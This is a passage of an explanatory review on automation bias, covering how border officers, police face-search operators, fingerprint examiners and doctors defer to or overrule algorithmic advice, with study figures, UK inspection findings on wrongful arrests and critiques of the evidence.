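If the successful participants can repeat their performance, an agency could look for people like them. They tended to be good at matching faces without the system and to trust it. But there were only two errors to catch, so some of them were probably lucky, and the researchers did not test them again. The faces were also easier than intended. In the earlier Experiment 1a, people who were better at matching faces without the system did not gain more from using it, though they had less room to improve.

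### Rare impostors

In most of these experiments, half of the pairs showed different people. At a border, nearly everyone carries their own passport, and people who rarely see mismatches are more likely to miss them. Earlier research found that participants missed about a quarter of mismatches when half of the pairs were mismatched, and nearly half when only a tenth were.

In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) used 160 pairs of faces, of which only 16 were mismatches. They chose the faces to reflect the ethnic make-up of London, where their participants lived. They used a real algorithm's unaltered outputs, which were right on every pair, and participants knew that the algorithm had been more than 99.9% accurate in earlier tests. Participants judged each pair, saw the output and then judged the pair again.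 One group of 54 saw a similarity score, and another group of 56 saw only "match" or "mismatch".

The algorithm made no errors in this experiment, so participants could have scored 100% by agreeing with every output, but none did. The experiment therefore measures only under-reliance, not how many wrong outputs people would have accepted. It also rules out one explanation for the overrides in the other experiments, that participants had noticed planted errors and lost confidence in the system.

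People who saw only the verdict and people who saw similarity scores were equally good at telling matches from mismatches, which agrees with what Carragher and Hancock found for similarity scores. But those who saw only the verdict said "match" more readily, so they missed more impostors. They did this even in their first answers, before they saw the output for that pair, so it looks like a habit they picked up over the session. People who saw scores could tell a narrow match from a clear one, and their confidence moved less when the score was close to the threshold.

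Mueller and colleagues conclude that border officers should see a score. The finding is promising, but the people who saw scores and those who saw only verdicts took part in separate studies, so chance differences between the groups may have contributed. It is also doubtful that the verdicts made anyone more biased, because a third group of 111 people, who judged the same faces without any system, were not significantly less ready to say "match" than those who saw verdicts. More likely, everyone leaned towards "match" because mismatches were rare, and the scores partly reduced this tendency.

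General attitudes to AI did not predict who followed the algorithm, but in the trust experiment, participants gained more when they rated their trust in that system above their confidence in themselves. A questionnaire about AI in general is therefore probably the wrong way for an agency to find out which officers will defer.

### Short looks and covered faces

Two further experiments made the faces harder to compare. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 people pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. After the faces disappeared, participants gave a first answer, saw the output of a system that was right 92.3% of the time, and gave a final answer. Accuracy rose from 65.3% on the first answer to 78.9% on the final one. It rose most when participants saw the faces for 2 seconds. They then changed their answer on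 17.7% of pairs, compared with 14.8% after 10 seconds.

The researchers expected hurried participants to also accept more of the system's errors, but they found no significant difference. On the pairs the system got wrong, final accuracy was 44% lower than first-answer accuracy after a 2-second look, 45% lower after 5 seconds and 31% lower after 10 seconds. The system made only two errors at each viewing time, so the researchers could easily have missed a real difference. They had also found no significant effects of time pressure in an earlier attempt with easier faces, so they had switched to a harder test.

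This experiment recorded participants' first answers, so it shows how well they chose when to defer. Hua and colleagues counted switches as a share of all pairs, including those on which the person and the system already agreed, but their other figures allow an estimate for disagreements alone. By that estimate, participants were only slightly more likely to switch when the system was right than when it was wrong. They switched in about half of the disagreements in which the system was right (1,513 of roughly 3,060) and about 40% of those in which it was wrong (138 of roughly 340).

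Participants sensibly deferred more when they felt unsure. They switched to the system's answer on about three pairs in ten when they had called their first answer a guess, and on about one in fifteen when they had called it definite. But these shares were almost the same whether the system was right or wrong. Participants could learn something about their own answer from feeling unsure, and very little about whether the system had made an error on that pair. They also couldn't look at the faces again after seeing the output, whereas an officer at a gate usually can.

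Barragan and colleagues also ran their random-label test with a digital mask over the lower half of one face in each pair. Changing the label from "different" to "same" raised false alarms from 16% to 21% when both faces were fully visible, and from 13% to 33% when one was masked. The label shifted the criterion by 0.45 with a mask, more than double the 0.21 without one. The "same" label may also have reduced sensitivity on masked faces, where d′ was 0.67, compared with 1.19 for the "different" label, but the margins of error overlap.

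Masks lowered accuracy from about 80% to between 63% and 70%, yet people who saw masked faces reported as much confidence as those who saw uncovered ones. This is a problem for any procedure that relies on officers to ask for help when they feel uncertain.

In a second study with 497 people and masked faces, Barragan and colleagues told participants that the algorithm was correct either 65% or 95% of the time. They conclude that making people aware of possible errors reduced the extra influence masks had given the labels. Carragher and Hancock found no benefit from stating the accuracy, but their participants saw clear photographs. Perhaps stating the accuracy matters more when people have little other information.

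### Should reviewers simply defer?

Participants would have scored higher on average by copying the system's answers in every experiment where it was right more than 90% of the time. In Experiment 1a, they would have gained 14 points. One could conclude that reviewers' main fault is stubbornness and that agencies should train them to accept the system's output.

A reviewer who accepts every output catches none of the system's errors, as Carragher and colleagues note about their own results. Trust improves a participant's score when the system is usually right, but complete trust makes the participant redundant, because an agency could get the same accuracy faster and at lower cost without a reviewer. The accuracy figures therefore support removing the reviewer or giving them a different task.

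Whether an imperfect reviewer is better than none depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. The average participant in the trust experiment caught 1.1 errors and overruled 2.6 correct outputs. If a missed error does more than about 2.3 times as much harm as a wrongful override, that participant did more good than harm. Many agencies would accept that ratio, but it applies only if all wrongful overrides are equally harmful. Overruling a correct "same" delays an honest traveller for a few minutes of questions, whereas overruling a correct "different" lets through an impostor the reviewer was there to stop.

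The ratio also gets worse as systems improve. Suppose a system is right 99.9% of the time and reviewers keep the same catch rate and wrongful override rate. In 10,000 cases, they would catch 5 or 6 of its 10 errors and overrule about 680 correct outputs. Reviewers would probably overrule a better system less often, but Mueller's participants still overruled one they knew was almost perfect.

Another argument for independent judgement is that it protects against a system much worse than anyone thinks. With the 54.8% system in Experiment 2a, participants scored 73.6%, about 19 points more than if they had copied it, but with the 92.9% system they scored about 9 points less than if they had copied it. Judged by average accuracy alone, such independence is better than copying only if there is roughly a one in three chance that the system is the poor one. An agency with that much doubt should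 test the system before using it. Still, a test may miss later changes, such as a moved camera or a different mix of travellers, and a reviewer who always defers won't notice them either.

The case for full deference is strong if the goal is average accuracy and the agency has good evidence about its system. It fails if the agency is relying on the reviewer to catch errors. The agency then needs a reviewer who can tell when to defer, and the participants in these experiments were poor at this. One way around the problem is to average judgements that the person and the system make separately.

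### From the laboratory to the passport gate

Nearly all of these participants were untrained, and the online ones were paid a few pounds for about half an hour or less. The lack of training matters less for basic skill than one might expect. Carragher and Hancock cite a study in which passport officers matched faces no better on average than untrained people, with individual officers scoring anywhere from 57% to 95%. Inexperience may matter more for deference. In the trust experiment, participants trusted the system slightly more after only 40 pairs, so officers who have watched a system work for years may overrule fewer of its correct outputs than these participants did, and also catch fewer of its errors.

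Another weakness is that the errors were planted. The algorithm had judged nearly all of those pairs correctly, and its genuine errors may be harder to spot. Carragher and Hancock found that people and the algorithm tended to struggle with the same pairs when both photographs showed one person (a correlation of 0.56), but less so when they showed two different people (0.27). Reviewers may therefore have a better chance of catching a wrongly accepted impostor than a wrongly rejected traveller, as long as they are still looking for impostors.

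The systems in Carragher and Hancock's experiments were also wrong far more often than a border gate should be, on between 2% and 45% of pairs. Frontex, the European border agency, requires gates to accept fewer than 0.1% of impostors and reject fewer than 5% of genuine travellers. Suppose a gate only just meets both limits and one traveller in 1,000 is an impostor. Among 1,000 travellers, it would reject about 50 genuine travellers and the one impostor, so about 98% of its "different" outputs would be wrong. It would accept an impostor about once in a million travellers.

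An officer at that gate would learn from experience that "different" nearly always means a false alarm, and might go a whole career without seeing a "same" that was wrong. Participants in the experiments with accurate systems learned that "different" was usually right, so their catch rates are a poor guide to what the officer would do when a rejected traveller really is an impostor.

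## Candidate lists in fingerprint and police face searches

A fingerprint or police face search returns a list of candidates for a possible match without identifying one as correct, whereas the software at a passport gate gives one answer about one pair of photographs. The search's advice consists of the candidates' order and scores.

Normally, at most one candidate on the list is the person sought, so a perfect reviewer who gets ten candidates rejects at least nine. Rejecting the seventh candidate doesn't overrule the software, which only ranked him seventh. Override rates are therefore of little use for judging reviewers of these lists. The reviewer has to decide whether the person sought is on the list and, if so, which candidate it is.

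### What rank and score are worth

In the National Physical Laboratory's test, the top candidate was almost always the right person if that person was in the database. If the person is not in the database, a search without a threshold still returns a top candidate, who is always wrong, so rank is a poor guide to whether the list includes the right person.

The chance that the top candidate is right is then almost exactly the share of wanted people who are in the database. With the same software, about 60% of top candidates will be right if six in ten wanted people have a custody photograph, and about 20% if two in ten do. An operator can't see this share on the screen. If the top candidate has usually been right in the past, that may be because most of the suspects had been arrested before, and that record is weak evidence about a suspect who has never been arrested.

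A threshold removes many of the lists that contain only wrong candidates, but it works better for some groups than for others. Suppose police search for 1,000 Black women, of whom 200 are in the database, and the software finds 190. At the 9.9% error rate that the laboratory measured for Black women, it would also return candidates for about 79 of the other 800, so nearly three in ten lists would contain only wrong candidates. At the 0.04% rate measured for White subjects, the same 1,000 searches would probably produce no such list. An operator could reasonably learn to trust the lists for White suspects and then give the same trust to lists for Black women, which contain only wrong candidates far more often.

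To test whether rank influences reviewers, a researcher has to show the same candidate in different positions. If examiners call a fingerprint a match more often when it is listed first than when it is listed sixth, its position has influenced them, whether or not the print really matches.

### Shuffled fingerprint results

An Automated Fingerprint Identification System, or AFIS, compares a crime-scene print with those in a database and ranks the most similar ones. An examiner then decides which of them, if any, came from the same finger. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) describes an experiment in which Dror and colleagues (2012) tested whether the ranking affects this decision. Dror's team ran AFIS searches on unknown prints and shuffled the results before giving them to examiners, so the print that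 looked like the software's first choice was at the top by chance.

The examiners spent more time on whichever print was at the top of the list. They also identified it as a match more often, whether or not it was the right print.

Because the order was random, the top prints were no better matches on average than the others, so their position must have caused the extra identifications. This is strong evidence of deference, and it comes from professional fingerprint examiners, unlike most of the evidence on labelled faces.

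Shuffling the candidate list shows that examiners follow rank, but it is weaker evidence of automation bias, which means giving the ranking more weight than it deserves. In ordinary work, the first print on the list is more likely to be right than the tenth, so an examiner with limited time should probably look at it longer. Shuffling removes this link between rank and similarity, so it doesn't show that examiners normally rely on rank too much.

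The risk of a false match is greatest when the right print isn't in the database. The top candidate is then the most similar print from somebody else, which forensic scientists call a close non-match. These are the hardest wrong candidates to reject, and the ranking directs the examiner's attention to the closest one. Some fingerprint specialists therefore want to hide the scores and shuffle the list.

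The viewing times suggest that rank could affect decisions by changing how long examiners study each print. An examiner who studies the top print for longer has more chances to notice details that agree with the print from the crime scene, while a correct print further down gets less study. This would fit Parasuraman and Manzey's view that automation bias works through attention. But the examiners may also have accepted a weaker resemblance in the top print because they thought the software had ranked it first, which would be closer to what Howard and colleagues found with labelled faces. The viewing times can't show which explanation is right, since people may also look longer at a print they already expect to match.

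Information about a case can sway fingerprint examiners even when no computer is involved. Dror and Charlton (2006) led examiners to believe that a suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi, then had them judge prints they had judged before. The examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgements. They might have changed some of these anyway, because people don't always judge the same prints the same way twice. But the information had more effect on difficult prints than on easy ones, so it matters how difficult the comparisons in a candidate list are.

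### Finding one face among eight

White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, measured this difficulty in a task where participants had no ranking to follow. They modelled the task on a passport fraud check in which officers search for earlier passports that show the applicant's face under another name.

The researchers used real Australian passport photographs. For each applicant, commercial software searched more than a million photographs and returned the eight that looked most similar. On half of the lists, the researchers replaced the least similar of the eight with an earlier photograph of the applicant. They then shuffled the eight photographs. Thirty-six students each went through 300 lists and either picked out the applicant or said the applicant wasn't there.

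The students were right on 45.1% of lists for adult applicants, 41.1% for adolescents and young adults, and 39.0% for children. They would have scored about 50% by answering "not there" every time, though they would never have caught a fraud that way. A score below 50% means that students picked a stranger from lists without the applicant more often than they picked the right person from lists that included the applicant. For adults, the difference was about 10 percentage points.

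Several features of the test made it hard. The two photographs of an adult applicant were on average 9.7 years apart. In an older experiment by Bruce and colleagues, people made errors on about 30% of ten-face line-ups even though the photographs were taken only minutes apart, in similar lighting. White's students also worked quickly, finishing in about 50 minutes on average, or roughly ten seconds per list and little more than one second per candidate. A police operator with one important case can take much longer, though the image is often worse.

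In a second experiment, White and colleagues found that passport officers who use the software daily did no better than students. Specialist facial examiners, who had more training and did more detailed comparison work, outperformed both groups by 20 percentage points. Their employer had also selected them for the role, so it is unclear how much of their advantage came from training. Daily practice alone seems insufficient, perhaps because officers rarely find out which of their decisions were wrong.

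White and colleagues conclude that human error could halve the accuracy measured in tests of the software alone. In an official US test, the algorithm they used had put the right person among the top eight candidates in about 90% of searches. If operators recognise that person only half of the time, they find the right person in about 45% of searches. Algorithms have improved greatly since 2015, so the right person is now more likely to be on the list. But a better algorithm may also find closer lookalikes, making it harder for operators to reject a list that doesn't include the right person.

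Stewart and Kukucka say that police face searches often return dozens or even hundreds of candidates, and they cite an experiment by Heyer and colleagues (2018) in which longer lists reduced identification accuracy. One possible reason is that each additional face gives the reviewer another chance to make a mistake. If a reviewer had a 5% chance of mistaking any given stranger for the suspect, the chance of making at least one such mistake would be 14% with 3 strangers, 34% with 8 and 92% with 50. The real increase should be slower, since faces further down the list are less similar to the suspect and the reviewer can compare candidates with each other.

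White's and Heyer's results show that people make many mistakes with candidate lists even when they have no ranking to follow, so a wrong identification isn't evidence of deference by itself. Neither set of results shows that people defer, but a long list gives reviewers a practical reason to use the ranking. Someone with 200 faces to examine may sensibly look closely at the first few and skim the rest, in which case the software's ranking largely determines the outcome.

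Many of the people doing this work have had no formal training. Stewart and Kukucka cite a 2023 report by the US Government Accountability Office, which found that only 5% of the FBI agents who used face recognition had completed such training. Across seven federal agencies, untrained staff had run nearly 60,000 searches.

### Random scores and a random criminal record

Stewart and Kukucka tested whether the details beside a candidate affect the choice. They recruited 156 US adults online to act as forensic facial examiners and excluded seven who had guessed the purpose of the study, which left 149. In each of two tasks, participants compared a suspect's face from a real surveillance camera with three candidates that a face recognition program had supposedly found. They rated each candidate's similarity to the suspect from 1 to 7, then named one as the culprit or chose "none of them".

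The candidates were lookalikes whom the researchers had found through reverse image searches, so "none of them" was always the right answer.

In the first task, each candidate had a "biometric confidence score" of 98, 90 or 84. In the second, each had a one-line biography instead. The biographies described one candidate as recently paroled after convictions for similar crimes, one as already in prison when this crime took place, and one as a former member of the US Coast Guard. The researchers assigned the scores and biographies at random.

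| Detail beside the candidate | Mean similarity rating | Share of identifications |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| Score of 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| Score of 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |
| Convicted of similar crimes | 3.53 | 51.2% |
| In prison at the time | 3.22 | 26.2% |
| Served in the Coast Guard | 3.14 | 22.6% |

The percentages count only participants who named someone, 110 in the first task and 84 in the second. The scores led to statistically significant differences in how similar participants rated the faces, but made no visible difference to whom they named. The 110 identifications in the first task divided almost evenly, with 38 for the face scored 98, 35 for the one scored 90 and 37 for the one scored 84.

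It is tempting to conclude that scores affect impressions but not decisions. There are several reasons for caution.

The sample was small for detecting a change in identifications. The 95% confidence interval around the 34.5% runs from about 26% to 43%, so a high score could have raised a candidate's chance of selection by several percentage points without the experiment detecting it. Some participants may also not have noticed the scores, since only 21 of the 149 made fewer than two mistakes on a six-item check of what they had seen. Even the lowest score, 84, may have looked like a strong match to someone who didn't know how the scale worked.

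Everyone who did the first task saw scores. Three high scores may have convinced people that the culprit was on the list, even if they didn't affect which candidate people chose. Nearly three-quarters of participants named an innocent man in the first task, compared with 57% in the task with biographies. But the two tasks used different faces, so the scores may not explain the difference.

The ratings are also hard to interpret, because the first face always had a score of 98, the second 90 and the third 84. The faces appeared in random order, so the result doesn't come from one man looking more like the suspect. But it could come from a face's position, its score or both. Participants might also have used the score as a hint about what rating to give, without seeing the face any differently.

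Position had no visible effect on identifications either, although it did in Dror's fingerprint experiment. Unlike Dror's participants, Stewart and Kukucka's were untrained, saw only three candidates, and had to rate each one before choosing. Having to look at each face separately may have weakened any effect of the order.

The supposed criminal record had a clearer effect. The candidate with similar convictions received about half of the identifications, compared with the third expected by chance. Participants also rated his face higher than the Coast Guard veteran's, although the overall effect of the biographies on ratings fell just short of statistical significance. Stewart and Kukucka caution that this doesn't establish that biographies are more persuasive than scores, because the faces were all of Black men in the biography task and all of White men in the score task. Most participants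 were White, and people generally find faces of another race harder to match, which may have made them more willing to use other information.

The operator's job is to say whether the faces match. A criminal record is relevant to the investigation, since a man with convictions for robbery is more likely to have committed another robbery than a man chosen at random. But if the record also influences the operator's answer, an investigator who weighs the match together with the record counts the record twice. A history with the police is even less useful for choosing between candidates from a database of custody photographs, because nearly all of them have one.

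Of the 84 participants who made an identification, 22 (26.2%) chose the man in prison, even though the text beside his photograph indicated that he could not have been at the scene. Stewart and Kukucka suspect that inattentive participants noticed that he was a prisoner but overlooked the dates.

### How a list becomes a single name

In British police forces, the person who reviews the candidate list often does not know the case. According to the government's guide *Police use of facial recognition*, an investigator who wants to identify a face sends the image to someone trained in the software. That operator looks through the candidates and, according to POST, passes verified matches to the investigating officer.

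By that point, the list is much more like the labels in the passport gate experiments. The investigator has one candidate and knows that both a computer and a trained colleague selected that person. Howard and colleagues found that labels from a human influenced people about as much as labels from a computer, so the operator's approval may sway the investigator even if he or she never sees a score. The investigator may also not know how close the second candidate was, or whether the operator hesitated.

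A second person looking at the same two faces is therefore a weaker safeguard than it appears, unless they decide without knowing the first person's answer. The investigator can add information from outside the photographs.

### What inspectors found in British forces

In November 2025, the Home Secretary asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to examine how forces use facial recognition searches. Inspectors visited seven forces and the National Crime Agency in March and April 2026. They reported that experienced investigators generally knew a potential match needs corroboration, but less experienced ones were often less clear about this. Some did not know that a match is intelligence and not evidence, according to LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*. Inspectors also found that less experienced investigators were more likely to request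 searches, as Biometric Update reports, so the results go disproportionately to people who are less likely to know that a match needs corroboration.

The inspectors found a small number of cases in which officers relied too heavily on the technology, "which led to inappropriate investigative action". Big Brother Watch, a British civil liberties group, says the same report found that some officers treated the scores as entirely accurate and made no follow-up inquiries. Both descriptions could fit the same cases, but neither includes a rate. The inspectors visited a minority of forces. "A small number" could also mean either that over-reliance is rare or that it is seldom recorded in the files.

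The state of the face search records makes the second possibility hard to dismiss. Police forces must audit 1% of these records, and LBC reports the results that the National Police Chiefs' Council collected.

| Result of the audit requirement | Forces |
|---|---|
| Audited the required number | 2 |
| Audited more than required | 10 |
| Had not appointed an auditor | 7 |
| Had an auditor without access to the database | 2 |
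| Sent no return or an incomplete one | 22 |

These add up to 43, the number of police forces in England and Wales, so apparently only 12 forces could show they had met the requirement.

A small force that complied fully would still learn little from its audit. Biometric Update says that several forces made fewer than 1,000 search requests in the year to March 2026. A force with 1,000 requests would audit 10. If officers had relied too heavily on the software in 2% of cases, there would be only an 18% chance that the audit included at least one of them. The auditor would also need to recognise it, which depends on what the officers wrote down.

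The Home Office published a survey of 779 users of the Police National Database alongside the inspection. Nearly two-thirds could not recall any training on face recognition in the past year. The same survey produced the earlier finding that about a third were wrong or unsure about whether a match counts as identification evidence. Only 13% of eligible users responded, and they may not be typical. But even if everyone who didn't respond knew the rule, around 260 of the roughly 6,000 eligible users did not. The survey covered people with access to the database, while HMICFRS is particularly concerned about investigators. Most existing guidance and training is for database operators, so investigators may well know less.

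The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, has also audited police use of face recognition. Its *why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) reports that the audits found room to improve staff training and keep policies up to date. The regulator says all forces should routinely test for bias and discriminatory outcomes, whether they come from the technology's design, its training data or the choice of people on a watchlist. Muncaster's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* (2026) reports that by August the ICO was publicly urging forces to follow its recommendations. Tests for bias from the design, training data or watchlist would not detect errors that operators add when they choose between candidates. To detect those errors, a force would need to know how often operators accept wrong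 candidates of different ethnic groups.

Forces make more than 300,000 of these searches a year, but HMICFRS found that they generally could not show that the searches had improved their performance. Complaints from forces were enough to make the chiefs' council reverse a higher threshold in November 2024, the same month it was introduced. The forces may have been right that they were losing useful leads, but without records of how leads turned out, they couldn't compare that loss with the number of wrong candidates the higher threshold had removed.

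The inspectorate doesn't recommend giving up the technology. It points out that searches can identify missing or dead people, and that they reduce the need to publish suspects' images in public appeals. Its 16 recommendations include better guidance and training for investigators. Chief Constable Amanda Blakeman, who leads on the database for the chiefs' council, told LBC that work on training, supervision and performance monitoring was already under way. The inspectorate wants the council to set requirements by the end of 2027 for what forces record about their searches, so better figures may not be available soon.

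### Where the check failed in wrongful arrests

Several people could have stopped Alvi Choudhury's arrest. The Home Office's procedure required an operator to accept him as a match before Thames Valley officers compared the images and asked Hampshire police to arrest him.

If Choudhury's account is right, some officers concluded from the pictures that he was the burglar, and others at the police station later saw from the pictures that he wasn't. The first officers may have deferred to the computer, which had just given them a match. The case doesn't show whether they did, because people also differ greatly in how well they match faces, and the later officers had the advantage of meeting him.

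The police force says the arrest rested on the officers' own visual assessment. But the officers compared the same two faces as the software had, so their assessment added no new evidence to the match.

Suppose one person in 100,000 looks enough like a burglar to convince an officer. If police find a man through a fingerprint at the scene and he also resembles the burglar, the resemblance is strong additional evidence because it would rarely occur by chance. But a database of 10 million people would contain about 100 strangers who look that similar, and the search is designed to find them. An officer who agrees that one of them looks like the burglar has confirmed that the search worked as intended, but hasn't corroborated the match.

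Big Brother Watch mentions another British case, in which a roofer in Harlesden, north-west London, was wrongly arrested and taken to court. Choudhury's case ended at the police station, but in the roofer's case, whatever checks the police and prosecutors made after the arrest didn't stop the mistake from reaching court. By the time an error gets that far, more people have looked at it, but each of them may have assumed that somebody earlier had checked.

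Cases like these show that a wrong candidate can get past every human check. Campaigners already see this as a strong argument for restrictions. Big Brother Watch says there may be a place for these searches under limits like those on DNA and fingerprints. Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group, goes further in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* (2025), calling the technology too dangerous whether or not it is fully accurate. Both positions rest partly on judgements about how much power the police should have, which error rates cannot settle.

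A list of known cases doesn't provide an error rate. Dividing two known British cases by 300,000 searches a year would give one in 150,000, but that figure means almost nothing because many searches produce no candidate for a person to check. The most relevant denominator for a wrongful arrest rate is the number of matches that led to an arrest, which is smaller still than the number of searches that produced a candidate.

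The number of mistakes is just as uncertain. Police may release someone without telling them that a face search led to the arrest, and people without a lawyer or an interested reporter may never learn why the police suspected them. Someone without an alibi may never prove that the match was wrong. HMICFRS could not establish with certainty whether the known bias in the algorithm had contributed to any wrongful arrests.

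Collections of wrongful arrests also leave out the cases where an operator correctly rejected a lookalike, because those lead to no arrest and no news report. To estimate what share of wrong candidates operators catch, a force would need to know how many they rejected as well as how many they accepted. Apart from its length, a collection of wrongful arrests would look much the same whether operators caught 20% of wrong candidates or 99%.

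### Deference, ignorance of the rule and skipped inquiries

Officers can arrest the wrong person for quite different reasons, though inspectors and campaigners often describe all of these failures as over-reliance on the technology.

An operator defers to the system if she accepts a face because it is first on the candidate list and would have rejected it in twentieth place. Her case file would probably look like the file for any other identification. To detect the deference, researchers would have to show operators the same candidates in a different order, as Dror and colleagues did with fingerprints.

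An investigator might instead believe that a match is legally sufficient to identify a suspect, and may have no view of his own about the faces. A questionnaire can reveal this mistake about what a match can prove, as the Home Office survey did among database users. The survey is therefore good evidence that some users did not know the rule, but it did not measure how much the software sways anyone's judgement of a face.

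Other investigators know the rule and still make no inquiries before the arrest. They may be short of time, or think that their own comparison of the photographs counts as corroboration. A case file could reveal this, because it would contain no record of inquiries into the suspect's address or movements. The inspectors found that officers did not always corroborate matches, which is evidence of skipped inquiries. Deference could be one cause, since an officer who is already certain sees less reason to investigate further, but inspecting files can't distinguish it from a heavy workload.

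Finally, everyone may follow the procedure and still identify the wrong person because the candidate looks very much like the suspect. White's students made many such mistakes without any ranking.

Training can correct an investigator who doesn't know the rule, but it is less likely to help an operator swayed by a ranking, since warnings did not stop Fysh and Bindemann's students from following wrong labels. Requiring evidence from outside the photographs before an arrest, as some police rules and legal settlements do, could catch either kind of mistake. Officers who asked where Choudhury had been on the day of the burglary would have had reason to doubt the match even if they still thought the two faces were the same.

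## Medical, military and language-model advice

Most participants in the face matching experiments had no training in the task and little at stake. Doctors and soldiers know far more about their own work, so they might recognise wrong advice that a student would accept. Several research groups have tested this by giving professionals and trainees advice that was sometimes wrong.

### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

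Radiologists categorise mammograms on a standard scale called BI-RADS, which helps doctors decide what to do next. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists categorised 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Experience | Radiologists | Accuracy, right suggestion | Accuracy, wrong suggestion | Accuracy on all 40 |
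|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The last column is the average of the two before it, weighted by the 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions. The suggestions were right 70% of the time, so the first two groups would have done better by copying all of them. The very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years' experience, did about as well as the suggestions.

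Experience changed radiologists' accuracy by less than 3 percentage points when the AI's suggestion was right and by about 26 points when it was wrong. A hospital whose AI is nearly always right would therefore see little difference between its new and veteran radiologists if it compared only their overall accuracy.

These figures may understate how often radiologists rejected wrong suggestions, because BI-RADS has several categories and a radiologist could reject a wrong suggestion and then choose another wrong category. The inexperienced group rejected at least 19.8% of the wrong suggestions, and probably more.

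The experiment also included no readings without AI suggestions, so the fall from about 80% to 20% combines the help from correct suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. For example, if the inexperienced radiologists would have scored 60% alone, correct suggestions added 20 points and wrong ones took away 40.

Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow a suggestion that was too high on the scale. That mistake is more likely to lead to unnecessary tests for a healthy woman than to a missed cancer. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the society that published the study, adds that reading times fell as the session went on. The radiologists may have been getting used to the software or checking less.

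*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls this the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias but warns against applying the figures directly to practice, partly because the AI system was simulated.

### Experience and relevant training

In a smaller experiment, reported in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans twice, once with AI and once without. On some scans, the AI marked an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel) where there was only a harmless variation in the vessels.

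Inexperienced readers gave these scans the lowest rating of suspicion in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 with its false marks. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

The most and least experienced readers were therefore equally good at clearing these scans when they worked alone, and experience made a difference only when a false mark appeared. This suggests that knowing more of the answers isn't the only reason experts resist wrong advice, and that experience may also make them readier to trust their own reading of a scan. But 30 readings per group from nine people means about three readers in each group, so one unusually suggestible novice could account for much of the result.

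*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* compared radiology residents early in their specialist training with advanced residents who had completed a placement in breast imaging. When the patient had cancer, misleading risk estimates nearly halved the early-stage residents' accuracy. The advanced residents did about as well with misleading estimates as with correct ones.

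Those advanced residents had far less experience than Dratsch's veterans, whose accuracy fell a lot when the suggestions were wrong, so years in the job can't be the whole explanation. Recent training in the particular task may matter more. It seemed to among White's passport staff, where specialists did better than officers who used the software every day. The form of the advice may also matter, because a radiologist can copy a suggested category but still has to turn a risk estimate into a decision. The two experiments differ in too many ways to separate these explanations.

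### Correct judgements abandoned in pathology

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) looked for cases in which professionals gave up a correct judgement after seeing wrong advice. They recruited 28 people who work with tissue samples, including 25 pathologists. More than half had over 15 years' experience. Each person estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later they repeated the estimates on the same images with an AI system's estimate on the screen.

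The study used a real AI system. It was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest, partly because many images came from different sources than its training data.

The percentage matters because direct DNA sequencing, a genetic test that helps doctors choose a treatment, needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells. If a pathologist overestimates the percentage in a sample that has too few, the test may miss a mutation. Rosbach and colleagues therefore counted an estimate as correct if it was on the same side of 25% as the true percentage.

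In 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI (7%), a participant who had been correct without the AI switched to the wrong side of the line, in agreement with the AI. In another 29, a participant who had been wrong switched to the correct side. By this measure, switching towards the AI introduced slightly more errors than it corrected.

Yet the estimates became more accurate overall. Their average distance from the true percentage fell from 13.6 to 11.7 points when participants had no time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 when they had a 10-second countdown. Both results can be true. Someone who moves from 40% to 60% when the truth is 65% gets much closer without crossing the cutoff for a suitable sample. But a small change from 27% to 22% when the truth is 28% leads the participant to wrongly conclude that the sample is unsuitable. A laboratory that judged the AI by average error would overlook wrong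 conclusions of this kind.

The 7% figure is a share of all estimates, including those on which the AI was right, so it understates how often pathologists were swayed by wrong advice when they received it. But it may also overstate the AI's effect, because no group made both sets of estimates without AI. Pathologists often disagree about these percentages, and some estimates would probably have changed from right to wrong on a second look anyway. Earlier medical studies found rates of 6% to 11%, according to a review that Rosbach and colleagues cite, but the similarity means little unless those studies used the same denominator.

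In Rosbach and colleagues' statistical model, participants gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.44 and their own earlier estimate 0.55. People usually give advice a weight of roughly 0.3, but in most advice experiments they revise an answer they have just given, whereas these pathologists had answered two weeks earlier and may have forgotten their estimates. Looking at the image afresh would also tend to bring their answer closer to a good AI estimate, whether or not they deferred to it. Some deference is still likely, because participants moved towards the AI even on images where this made their estimate worse.

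### Diagnosis with a language model

A chatbot's advice can include a written argument as well as an answer. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on language models that included how to evaluate the models' output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and were free to consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors received its advice unchanged. For the others, the researchers inserted serious errors into the advice on three of the cases.

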